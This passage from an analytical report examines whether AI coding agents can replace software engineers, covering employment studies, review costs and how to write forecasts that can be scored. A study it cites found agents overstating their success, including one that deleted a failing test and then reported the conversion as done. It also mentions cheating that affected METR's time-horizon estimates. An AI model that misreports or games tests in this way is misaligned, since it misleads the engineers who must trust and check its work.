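Agents often lack context that employees have. When an agent starts on the double-booking bug at the dental software company, it can read the code, but it may not know that one clinic asked for overlapping appointments last year because the clinic treats families together. Access to internal systems can help. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents instead, and one team stopped holding them. So the gap has narrowed,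 at least at OpenAI, for information that the company has written down. None of the studies measured how agents perform when they need information that exists only in people's heads.

Many standards are also unwritten. The maintainers who rejected working code for its style were applying conventions that the problem description did not mention. Anthropic's models got better at following such conventions during 2025, and projects can put more of them in writing. Examples are not always enough to teach a model a house style, however. In Epoch's October test, Fable 5.1 saw many graphics in the house style and still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Agents seem to have learned the conventions of code faster than those of design, but without a maintainer study of 2026 models it is unclear how much of the gap in code remains.

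Other requirements concern what the software must do, and clients often discover them only when something goes wrong. A fix that blocks all overlapping appointments would solve the reported bug and pass a test for it, but a clinic that treats families together needs some appointments to overlap. Hidden requirements might also help explain the low success rate on inference and serving code, which has to stay fast and reliable under real traffic. An agent could reduce this problem by asking questions before it starts. But the Remote Labor Index relies on written briefs, and SWE-bench gives agents nobody to ask, so neither can measure whether newer models do this better.

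Even a good agent saves time only if checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes an engineer t hours by hand, and instructing the agent and reviewing the result takes r hours. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the engineer otherwise does the task by hand, the expected time is

r + (1 − p) × t,

so the agent saves time only if p is greater than r/t. At the 46% that OpenAI reported for October, delegating a three-hour task pays off if instruction and review take less than 83 minutes. At the 23% of March, the limit was 41 minutes. If the 25% for inference and serving code held for tasks of this length, the limit would be 45 minutes.

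The formula assumes that the engineer notices every failure, which is harder when the agent misreports what it has done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to look for misreporting in thousands of SWE-chat sessions, and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't get to work. The rate was 0.1% in sessions from Transluce, the research group that ran the study. Even a rate of 1.8% makes review slower, because an engineer who can't tell which reports are false has to check the true ones as well.

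Because agents now succeed more often, delegating work to them can be worthwhile even if it requires more review than before, but these studies don't show whether review has become faster. If review time grows with task length, an agent that can do a week's work might still leave an engineer with a day or more of review.

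## What employment data show so far

If employers are adopting AI as a substitute for engineers, as P3 assumes, employment records should eventually show it. Most studies compare the years before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their data end by mid-2026, so they can't show the effects of the models released in autumn 2026.

### Coders and their colleagues

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study "coders", people in occupations for which O\*NET rates programming as an important skill. The group includes software developers, programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists, and makes up about 3.7% of US employment.

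Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since. This could simply mean that the industries that employ coders have slowed down. Crane and Soto, both economists at the Federal Reserve, therefore worked out how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept pace with their colleagues. For each industry i, they took the growth rate g(i) of employment among everyone who is not a coder. They then averaged these rates, weighting each industry by s(i), the share of all coders who work in it:

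counterfactual growth = Σ s(i) × g(i).

Suppose 60% of coders work at software companies and 40% at banks. If the number of other staff grows by 5% at software companies and 1% at banks, the counterfactual growth for coders is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%. If the number of coders actually grows by 1%, the 2.4-point shortfall must come from something that affected coders more than their colleagues. The method assumes that without such a shock, each industry would keep the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank.

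Relative to this counterfactual, growth in coder employment slowed by 3.2 percentage points a year after November 2022, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 4.5 points. Coders had already been falling behind by about 1 point a year, and the gap has since grown by about 4 points a year. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no comparable slowdown. They calculate that there would be about 500,000 more coding jobs without the slowdown, but they don't conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs, because many of the people concerned will have found other work.

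The counterfactual for coders includes AI's effects on their colleagues, so it is not quite the world without AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It rises if AI helps a software company grow and hire more sales staff, and falls if AI replaces the company's support staff. An occupation can also fall short of its counterfactual without shrinking. When Crane and Soto applied their method to bank tellers after 1980, they found a large negative shock, although the number of tellers held steady because banking grew.

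The timing is also ambiguous. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, when AI had become much better at programming, but a statistical test dated the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. When Crane and Soto made the group they counted as coders about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of their estimates stopped being statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method can't capture self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses. It is therefore much more certain that growth slowed than that AI caused the slowdown.

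### The youngest workers

Payroll records are better than household surveys for tracking 23-year-old developers, because the surveys cover too few people to do this reliably. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into five groups.

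Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%.

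The 19% covers many occupations besides software, such as customer service. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, shows large declines in developer employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

Employers reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Separations among young workers, which include dismissals and resignations, also fell, by at least as much where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. Base pay hardly changed. Autor and Thompson instead expected junior engineers' pay to fall and thought their numbers might grow. Pay may be slow to adjust, and base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income.

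Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present the 19% as AI's effect. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18% to 9%. Which figure better reflects AI's effect depends on why education matters. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, the gap without that control includes the effect of that damage.

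The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms, and it misses start-ups because it follows a fixed set of firms. In the American Community Survey, a much larger official survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. The payroll figures are more trustworthy for these sectors than for young workers in general.

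### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations can't show whether the employers who use AI are the ones hiring fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) examined this directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up only 3.7% of the firms but employing about 16% of the workers.

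Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no break in trend. The adopters did not dismiss more juniors, and juniors left them less often than before, but hiring fell by much more than departures did. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in the adopters' adverts for junior jobs but not for senior jobs, as P3 would predict if the substitution so far is limited to junior work.

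The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger consider this too early for AI to have taken over much work, and suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline could be temporary. Crane and Soto similarly argue that when hiring and firing coders are both expensive, a firm that expects to need fewer of them next year has reason to stop hiring now, even if AI has not yet made anyone more productive.

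Firms chose whether to adopt AI, so something else about the adopters might explain the difference. The study also counts a firm as a non-adopter if its staff use AI without a specialist to set it up, which probably makes the estimate too small. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark that was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The two results may be compatible, since a firm that recruits a specialist is making a larger change than one that encourages employees to try a chatbot. Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, which was the best protected against selection bias, also found less hiring of technical workers and no change in their total number.

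### Other possible causes

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to finance growth. Crane and Soto's counterfactual removes this effect if it reduced hiring of coders and their colleagues equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap for the youngest workers barely moved. Their measure comes mostly from goods-producing industries, so it may fit software poorly. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether junior employment at adopters reacts unusually strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates and found no evidence that it does. The best argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

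Over-hiring during the pandemic is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the industries that employ the most coders, total employment grew by 4.7% a year from February 2020 to October 2022 and has since fallen by 1% a year. Crane and Soto found that it is now close to its pre-pandemic trend, so over-hiring could explain why these industries stopped growing. It would explain why coders fell behind their colleagues only if companies had hired too many coders in particular, which is plausible. The payroll data weaken this explanation for young workers. Exposed young workers gained about 13 points on their less exposed peers by mid-2020 and had lost that advantage by November 2022. They then lost another 17 points, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

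A change in tax law also took effect in 2022. Companies had to deduct research costs, including most software development, over several years instead of immediately. This raised the cost of developers relative to their colleagues, so comparing the two groups does not remove the effect of the tax change. Crane and Soto therefore looked separately at industries with few coders, where research costs should matter less, and still found a slowdown of 3 points a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap among young workers when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. Their result is good evidence that the tax change did not cause the general pattern, but it can't be used to estimate how much the change contributed to the decline among young developers, who were excluded from that analysis.

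None of these studies separates the effects of offshoring from those of AI for software engineers. Crane and Soto's method shows a negative shock to US data entry clerks from the 1990s, which they think offshoring may have caused, so it would also show a shock if programming jobs moved abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap even in occupations that people can't do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, but most programming can be done from abroad, so this finding doesn't rule out offshoring for software engineers. A firm that recruited an AI specialist and moved its junior jobs abroad in the same year would look like any other AI adopter in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data.

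Remote work within the country is another possible cause of the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms prefer people with experience. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Occupations exposed to AI are mostly the same ones that people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). Analysed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

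Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as their payroll data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the data sets, and nobody has resolved it yet. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, so comparing occupations will probably never settle which matters more for them. Comparing firms is more promising, because some let their developers work from home without adopting AI, while others adopted AI without letting them work from home.

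### Job postings

*AI and Job Postings*, an article by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US job postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. The period starts with the launch of Claude Code, when postings were falling, so the rise is larger than it would be from a slightly earlier date. In the version of the index published as FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), postings rose by only 9% from 7 February 2025 to 1 May 2026.

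The recovery also started from a low point, since software postings had fallen by more than half during 2022 and 2023. In June 2026 they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs combined were back at theirs.

Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, which Indeed's researchers interpret as growing demand for experienced people. In another article, Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 69% of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026 were for senior roles. If both articles define "senior" in the same way, other postings must have grown almost as fast as senior ones, so the recovery has not made software recruitment much more senior. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, quoted by the AI company IntuitionLabs, likewise found junior and senior hiring in occupations exposed to AI moving "broadly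 in parallel".

Job postings also do not measure hiring directly. Employers may fill several jobs from one advert or none, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI can lead employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling. The rise is good evidence that employers were still trying to recruit engineers a year after coding agents arrived, but weaker evidence that they were employing more of them. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on the whole economy found no significant overall effect of AI adoption on firms' postings, but points out that firms may have cut postings in some occupations and added them in others.

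### AI as the stated reason for layoffs

Several software companies announced large layoffs in 2026, and reports connected them with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three of them.

| Company | Jobs cut | Stated or reported link to AI | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (February) | 4,000 | Founder Jack Dorsey said AI allowed smaller teams | Headcount had more than tripled in the pandemic; financial pressure |
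| Snap (April) | About 1,000 | Chief executive Evan Spiegel mainly cited AI | An activist investor was demanding cuts; losses every full year since 2017 |
| Intuit (May) | 3,000 | Press linked the cuts to deals with Anthropic and OpenAI | The chief executive said that none of it had to do with AI |

The details support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts. At Snap, for instance, 150 of the cuts were in various roles in the augmented reality division, whereas AI would probably reduce programming jobs throughout the company. Still, financial pressure and AI can both contribute to a layoff. A company that needs to save money may dismiss engineers because it thinks AI will let the others handle the work, and outsiders can't tell how many jobs it would have cut without AI.

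Executives also have a motive to exaggerate AI's role. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

Companies may have an incentive not to report automation as a reason for layoffs on official forms, since they gain nothing by doing so and might attract bad publicity. Since March 2025, employers in New York State who give notice of a mass layoff have had to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason and, if so, which technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, so employers had attributed 46 of about 25,000 layoffs in the notices to AI, or 0.2%. The notices also cover only large layoffs in one state,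 and they miss jobs that employers decided not to fill.

AI can affect employment before it does much work, because employers may cut jobs in anticipation of it. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, published in *Harvard Business Review*, 21% reported large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 39% reported small or moderate ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI that was already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold difference as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. They may be right, but the anticipatory cuts still eliminated jobs, even if employers later reverse them. The percentages count executives rather than jobs, and they are not specific to software. They also rely on the executives' own explanations, and executives may prefer to attribute cuts to AI.

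The difference between anticipated and actual substitution matters a great deal for P3. Employers who cut engineering jobs because of a forecast may have to rehire if the forecast is wrong, while those who have replaced engineers with working agents have little reason to.

### What early automation would look like

Total employment in a profession falls slowly when employers hire fewer beginners. Suppose 1,000 engineers start work at 22 each year and stay for 40 years. There are then 40,000 engineers, 4,000 of them aged 22 to 25. If employers cut the number of beginners by a quarter, after four years the youngest group is 25% smaller, but the profession has shrunk by only 2.5%. If hiring never recovers, the profession takes 40 years to shrink by a quarter.

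If employers stopped hiring beginners altogether, nine in ten engineers would still be in the profession after four years. The continued growth in coder employment is therefore weak evidence against a slow decline of the profession, but much better evidence against forecasts such as Mostaque's, in which programmers disappear within five years. That would require mass dismissals, and separations in exposed occupations have fallen. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI, so that trend could be changing.

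The example also shows that any lasting fall in hiring affects the youngest group first, whatever its cause, because older engineers already have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered whether a general slowdown in hiring could have produced their result, since graduates enter exposed occupations at a later age than other people start work. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests the slowdown doesn't fully explain the result. But at least five explanations still fit a decline limited to juniors, and they differ mainly in their predictions.

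| Account | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI can do juniors' tasks but not seniors' | Junior hiring stays low and senior employment holds up |
| Employers are cutting jobs in anticipation of better AI | Junior hiring recovers if AI disappoints them |
| Remote work makes beginners harder to train | Junior hiring recovers where teams return to the office or learn to train people remotely |
| Companies hired too many people in the pandemic | Junior hiring recovers once the surplus has gone |
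| AI is automating the profession, starting with the easiest work | Hiring and employment of experienced engineers fall too |

The last account predicts that the decline will spread to older engineers, but some of that would happen anyway as the smaller groups of beginners age. Someone who failed to find a first job at 25 in early 2023 was 28 by the summer of 2026. The missing beginners could therefore explain a shortage of developers in their late twenties, but not in their early thirties. The Stanford lab reports muted signs of the same pattern in exposed occupations up to the age of 34, but they are too weak to favour the last account over the others. Employment among developers over 34 was still growing in July 2026.

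## Writing forecasts that can be scored

A forecast can be tested against employment figures only if the forecaster has said in advance what would prove it wrong. Few people who predict the end of software engineering have done so. Small differences in wording can also move the predicted date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. When 774 of the researchers were asked about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116.

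An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. For any year t, a consistent forecaster must therefore accept that

P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t).

The combined forecasts break this rule by 69 years. Earlier surveys had the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 put the 50% date for all occupations 122 years away, more than 70 years after their date for all tasks.

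Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that they expected machines to take over late. The group they named most often was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes software developers. Thinking about a specific job such as surgeon may bring to mind physical skill and contact with patients, which the words "every task" do not. Respondents may also have considered adoption when answering about occupations, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. If so, part of the gap is a forecast about employers, which belongs under P3, not P1.

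The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

Even "nearly all tasks" is too vague. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could automate. The median forecasts were a 50% chance of 90% in 25 years and of 99% in 50 years, so raising the threshold from 90% to 99% added 25 years to the forecast. All these dates are now of historical interest because researchers gave them before coding agents existed, but the effects of wording still matter to anyone writing a question today.

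### Amodei's two forecasts

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* gives the March 2025 forecast in Amodei's own words. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He expected programmers to keep specifying and designing for a while, until AI took over those parts too. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced".

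A little over seven months later, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, scored the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood charitably read the forecast as applying only to Anthropic. The table combines Redwood's estimates with a later figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share | Verdict on "90% by September 2025" |
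|---|---|---|
| Lines merged across Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 | False |
| Lines merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Roughly true |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Unclear |
| Lines merged across Anthropic, measured later | More than 80% in May 2026 | Close, but eight months late |
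| All professional software | No good estimate | Almost certainly false |

Amodei defended the forecast in an interview that autumn, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he narrowed the claim to many of its teams.

Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production. It is also conservative, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines and counts code from other automatic tools as human-written. Differences like these may explain why Fortune quoted Cherny's "pretty much 100%" four months before his employer measured "more than 80%".

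Outside graders also disagreed. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the claim "False in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts as a measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the forecast, was more lenient and found that Amodei's main error was putting it too simply. The claim is probably best read as being about merged lines across Anthropic, since that is close to what engineers mean by code they have written. On that reading, the forecast was wrong at its deadline, but far less wrong than many people expected when he made it.

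Amodei also gave no probability, so nobody can score how confident he was. Redwood Research inferred about 65% for the six-month deadline. A common way to score such a number is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 65% would score 0.42 on this question, someone who gave 20% would score 0.04, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One question reveals little about a forecaster, but an average over many shows whether their confidence is justified.

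The January 2026 forecast is even harder to score. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates the session to 20 January, so the window, still open in early December 2026, closes on 20 January 2027.

Scoring the forecast on "most" and on "all" could well lead to opposite verdicts. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, but if "most" refers to tasks completed without help, OpenAI's October success rates of 35% to 46% fall a little short. "All" looks out of reach in the remaining weeks, because Hong found no model in November that met Epoch's standard for an employee, even on a handful of tasks. The word "might" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong in any case, since someone who sees a one-in-ten chance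 can use it honestly. Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, dropped the distinction between work and workers and wrote that engineers might soon be an "extinct species". Anyone who scores that version in January will be scoring a claim about employment that Amodei did not make in this passage.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The quotations come from *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), an Engadget story reprinted by Ammon News.

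OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal for that month. It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition covers only tasks, although "intern" is a job title. A human intern also learns over the summer how the team works, and notices when an instruction makes no sense.

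The definition doesn't set a success rate either, so an agent that finishes only one in ten three-day tasks would meet it. "Under human direction" also allows the help that agents needed in more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's claim is therefore reasonable by its own definition. It would probably have failed a stricter one, such as finishing 80% of such tasks unaided, because even in October agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

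OpenAI set the goal, defined it, collected the data and announced the result. This need not involve dishonesty, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if another organisation had done at least one of these things. For its March 2028 goal, OpenAI could publish its definition of an "AI researcher" now, together with a success rate and the name of an outside judge. To be useful, the definition would have to state how much of the planning the system must do, because OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced in August 2026.

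### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra published a much more precise forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. She thought METR might be unable to measure very long horizons, so she described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long to measure precisely but "probably around 40 hours" in reality.

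Within two months the median looked too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's suite at least some of the time, and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that almost exactly matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would be a little over 50 hours at New Year, about half her March guess.

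The January forecast was therefore too low, but not absurdly so. A forecast of 24 alone would have been wrong. Cotra also gave a range, which shows that she had put the chance of a result this high at about one in five.

Even this forecast leaves the method open to dispute. Nguyen and Fithian calculated different horizons from the same test results, and METR has shown how much its own modelling choices can change them. The most extreme case is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR also tested models on new, much longer tasks in November. A question about time horizons should therefore specify the set of tasks, the formula and the treatment of cheating.

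Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular achievements, which she scored in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). One was that AI would probably not be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By the summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs. Several people replied to Cotra that the agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She called the outcome ambiguous, but considered the milestone passed in spirit because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. The forecast was hard to score because it covered both doing the mathematics and writing the paper, and AI had done only the first.

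Cotra notes that she chose these achievements partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Scorable questions about engineers are prone to the same bias. It is much easier to write a clear question about whether a bug was repaired than about whether a meeting with two clinic managers went well, so a list of clear questions will tend to make AI look closer to doing the whole job than it is.

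Forecasts also need a rule for scoring partial hits, set in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its accuracy is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit. Each method is defensible, but a forecaster who chooses between them after seeing the results will usually pick the one that gives the highest score.

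### Milestones that nobody can observe

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones for coders and researchers by what a company would prefer. Under the definition from earlier in 2026, a leading AI company reaches the coder milestone when it would rather lose all its software engineers than the AI that does their work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the researcher milestone, "Superhuman AI Researcher", as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A further milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

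In November 2026, all the forecasters in the group expected the researcher milestone to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They gave the all-expert milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given the researcher milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their model, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance, so they used several methods to revise their dates.

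| Method | Researcher milestone |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods rely on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The November update focuses on the researcher milestone. An AI system that can replace researchers would also have to write their code, so a 2027 date for that milestone is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's first-quarter estimate of mid-2028 for coders.

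No company is likely to fire all its researchers to find out whether it has passed the milestone. Cotra's similar notion of "parity" has the same problem. A leading company reaches parity when it would do better to fire all its technical staff than to give up its agents. In January she had asked whether firing them would slow technical progress by less than 25%, and gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026. She expects companies to meet both conditions at about the same time, but a company can meet one without the other. The invented company in the first section has passed parity, yet firing its engineers would cut its output by a third, from 450 features to 300, which is over the 25% limit.

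A company could test such a preference on a small scale by having some randomly chosen teams work without agents for a month while agents run a few projects alone. The forecasters would also have to say what counts as a substantial slowdown. OpenAI's two-week pause of part of its training in the summer of 2026 is presumably too short to count, but a six-month delay at one company is harder to classify.

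News reports can make the comparison even less clear. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes Anthropic's pace as twice that of last year, while Lifland and colleagues compare it with the historical rate. These claims differ if progress had already sped up by last year.

### What resolution criteria need

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Each forecast above left out at least one of the following.

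| Element | What to settle in advance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Code, capability, preference or employment | "Intern" suggests a job, but the definition covers only tasks |
| Population | Whose code, work or jobs | "The code" could be Anthropic's or the world's |
| Threshold | A number | "Most, maybe all" covers everything from 51% to 100% |
| Baseline | The comparison and its date | "Twice as fast" as last year, or as the historical rate |
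| Date | A day on which the question closes | "Six to 12 months" has two deadlines |
| Data source | Who measures, and by which version of which method | One model's time horizon is 11 hours or more than 270 |
| Missing data | Whether to use a substitute, extend the deadline or cancel the question | The agents outgrow the test |
| Changed job titles | Whether to count people by title or by work | "Software engineers" become "builders" |

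### Five questions about software engineers

The following questions all concern 2028, the year in which Mostaque's forecast of no programmers falls due.

1. Share of code. In the last quarter of 2028, will AI write at least 90% of the lines that the median company in a panel of 20 merges into its production software? The companies join the panel in advance and use one method of attribution. Scripts that run once and code from older automatic tools don't count. If fewer than 12 companies report, the question is cancelled.
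2. Held-out projects. By 31 December 2028, will clients accept an AI system's work at least nine-tenths as often as they accept professionals' work on the same 100 unpublished projects? Each project would take a professional two to six weeks. The clients don't know who did the work. The AI system may ask them questions but gets no help from engineers, costs no more than a professional, and fails any project on which it cheats.
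3. A firm without engineers. Will any company with at least $10 million in annual software sales ship updates throughout 2028 while nobody who works for it, including contractors, spends more than an hour a week designing, writing, reviewing or running software? Finding out what customers want is allowed. An outside auditor must confirm the result, and without an audit the answer is no.
4. Headcount. Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics count no more than half as many programmers and software developers, taken together, in May 2028 as in May 2025? If the Bureau changes its categories, its own conversion table applies. A survey of neighbouring occupations adds back people who do the same work under another title.
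5. Entry-level hiring. Will the employers in ADP's payroll records hire no more than half as many developers aged 22 to 25 in 2028 as in 2025? The count uses the same employers in both years and the same rule for new titles. If ADP withdraws the data, a payroll firm named in advance replaces it.

Public data would not be enough to score a forecast of AI's share of code. Amplifying's *Claude Code* counted 12.5 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub that it could attribute to that agent in June 2026. Such estimates can swing by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next. The whole month's count is about a third of the commits that GitHub was receiving each day by the middle of the year, by Anthropic's figures. Nobody can work out AI's share from these two numbers, because the first is a minimum and the second may include private projects.

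The question about held-out projects compares AI with people because human work also fails. In METR's study, open-source maintainers approved 68% of human-written changes, so people would also have missed a fixed pass mark of 80%. Even with 100 projects, an acceptance rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a narrow result either way could be due to chance.

The baseline for entry-level hiring is 2025 because employment of young workers in exposed occupations had already fallen since 2022. With an earlier baseline, forecasters would get credit for predicting a decline that had already happened.

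### The questions in three scenarios

In one scenario, agents write all the code by 2028, but employers keep as many engineers as before to agree on requirements, review changes and run the live systems. In a second, AI stays roughly as it was in 2026, but a deep recession makes employers dismiss half their engineers and stop hiring beginners. In a third, agents write the code and almost everyone keeps their job, but employers now call the engineers "builders" and report them as product managers. The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI had actually automated the profession by 2028.

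| Question | Flat headcount | Recession | New titles | Profession automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out projects | No | No | No | Yes |
| Firm without engineers | No | No | No (yes if counted by title) | Yes |
| Headcount halved | No | Yes | No (yes if counted by title) | Yes |
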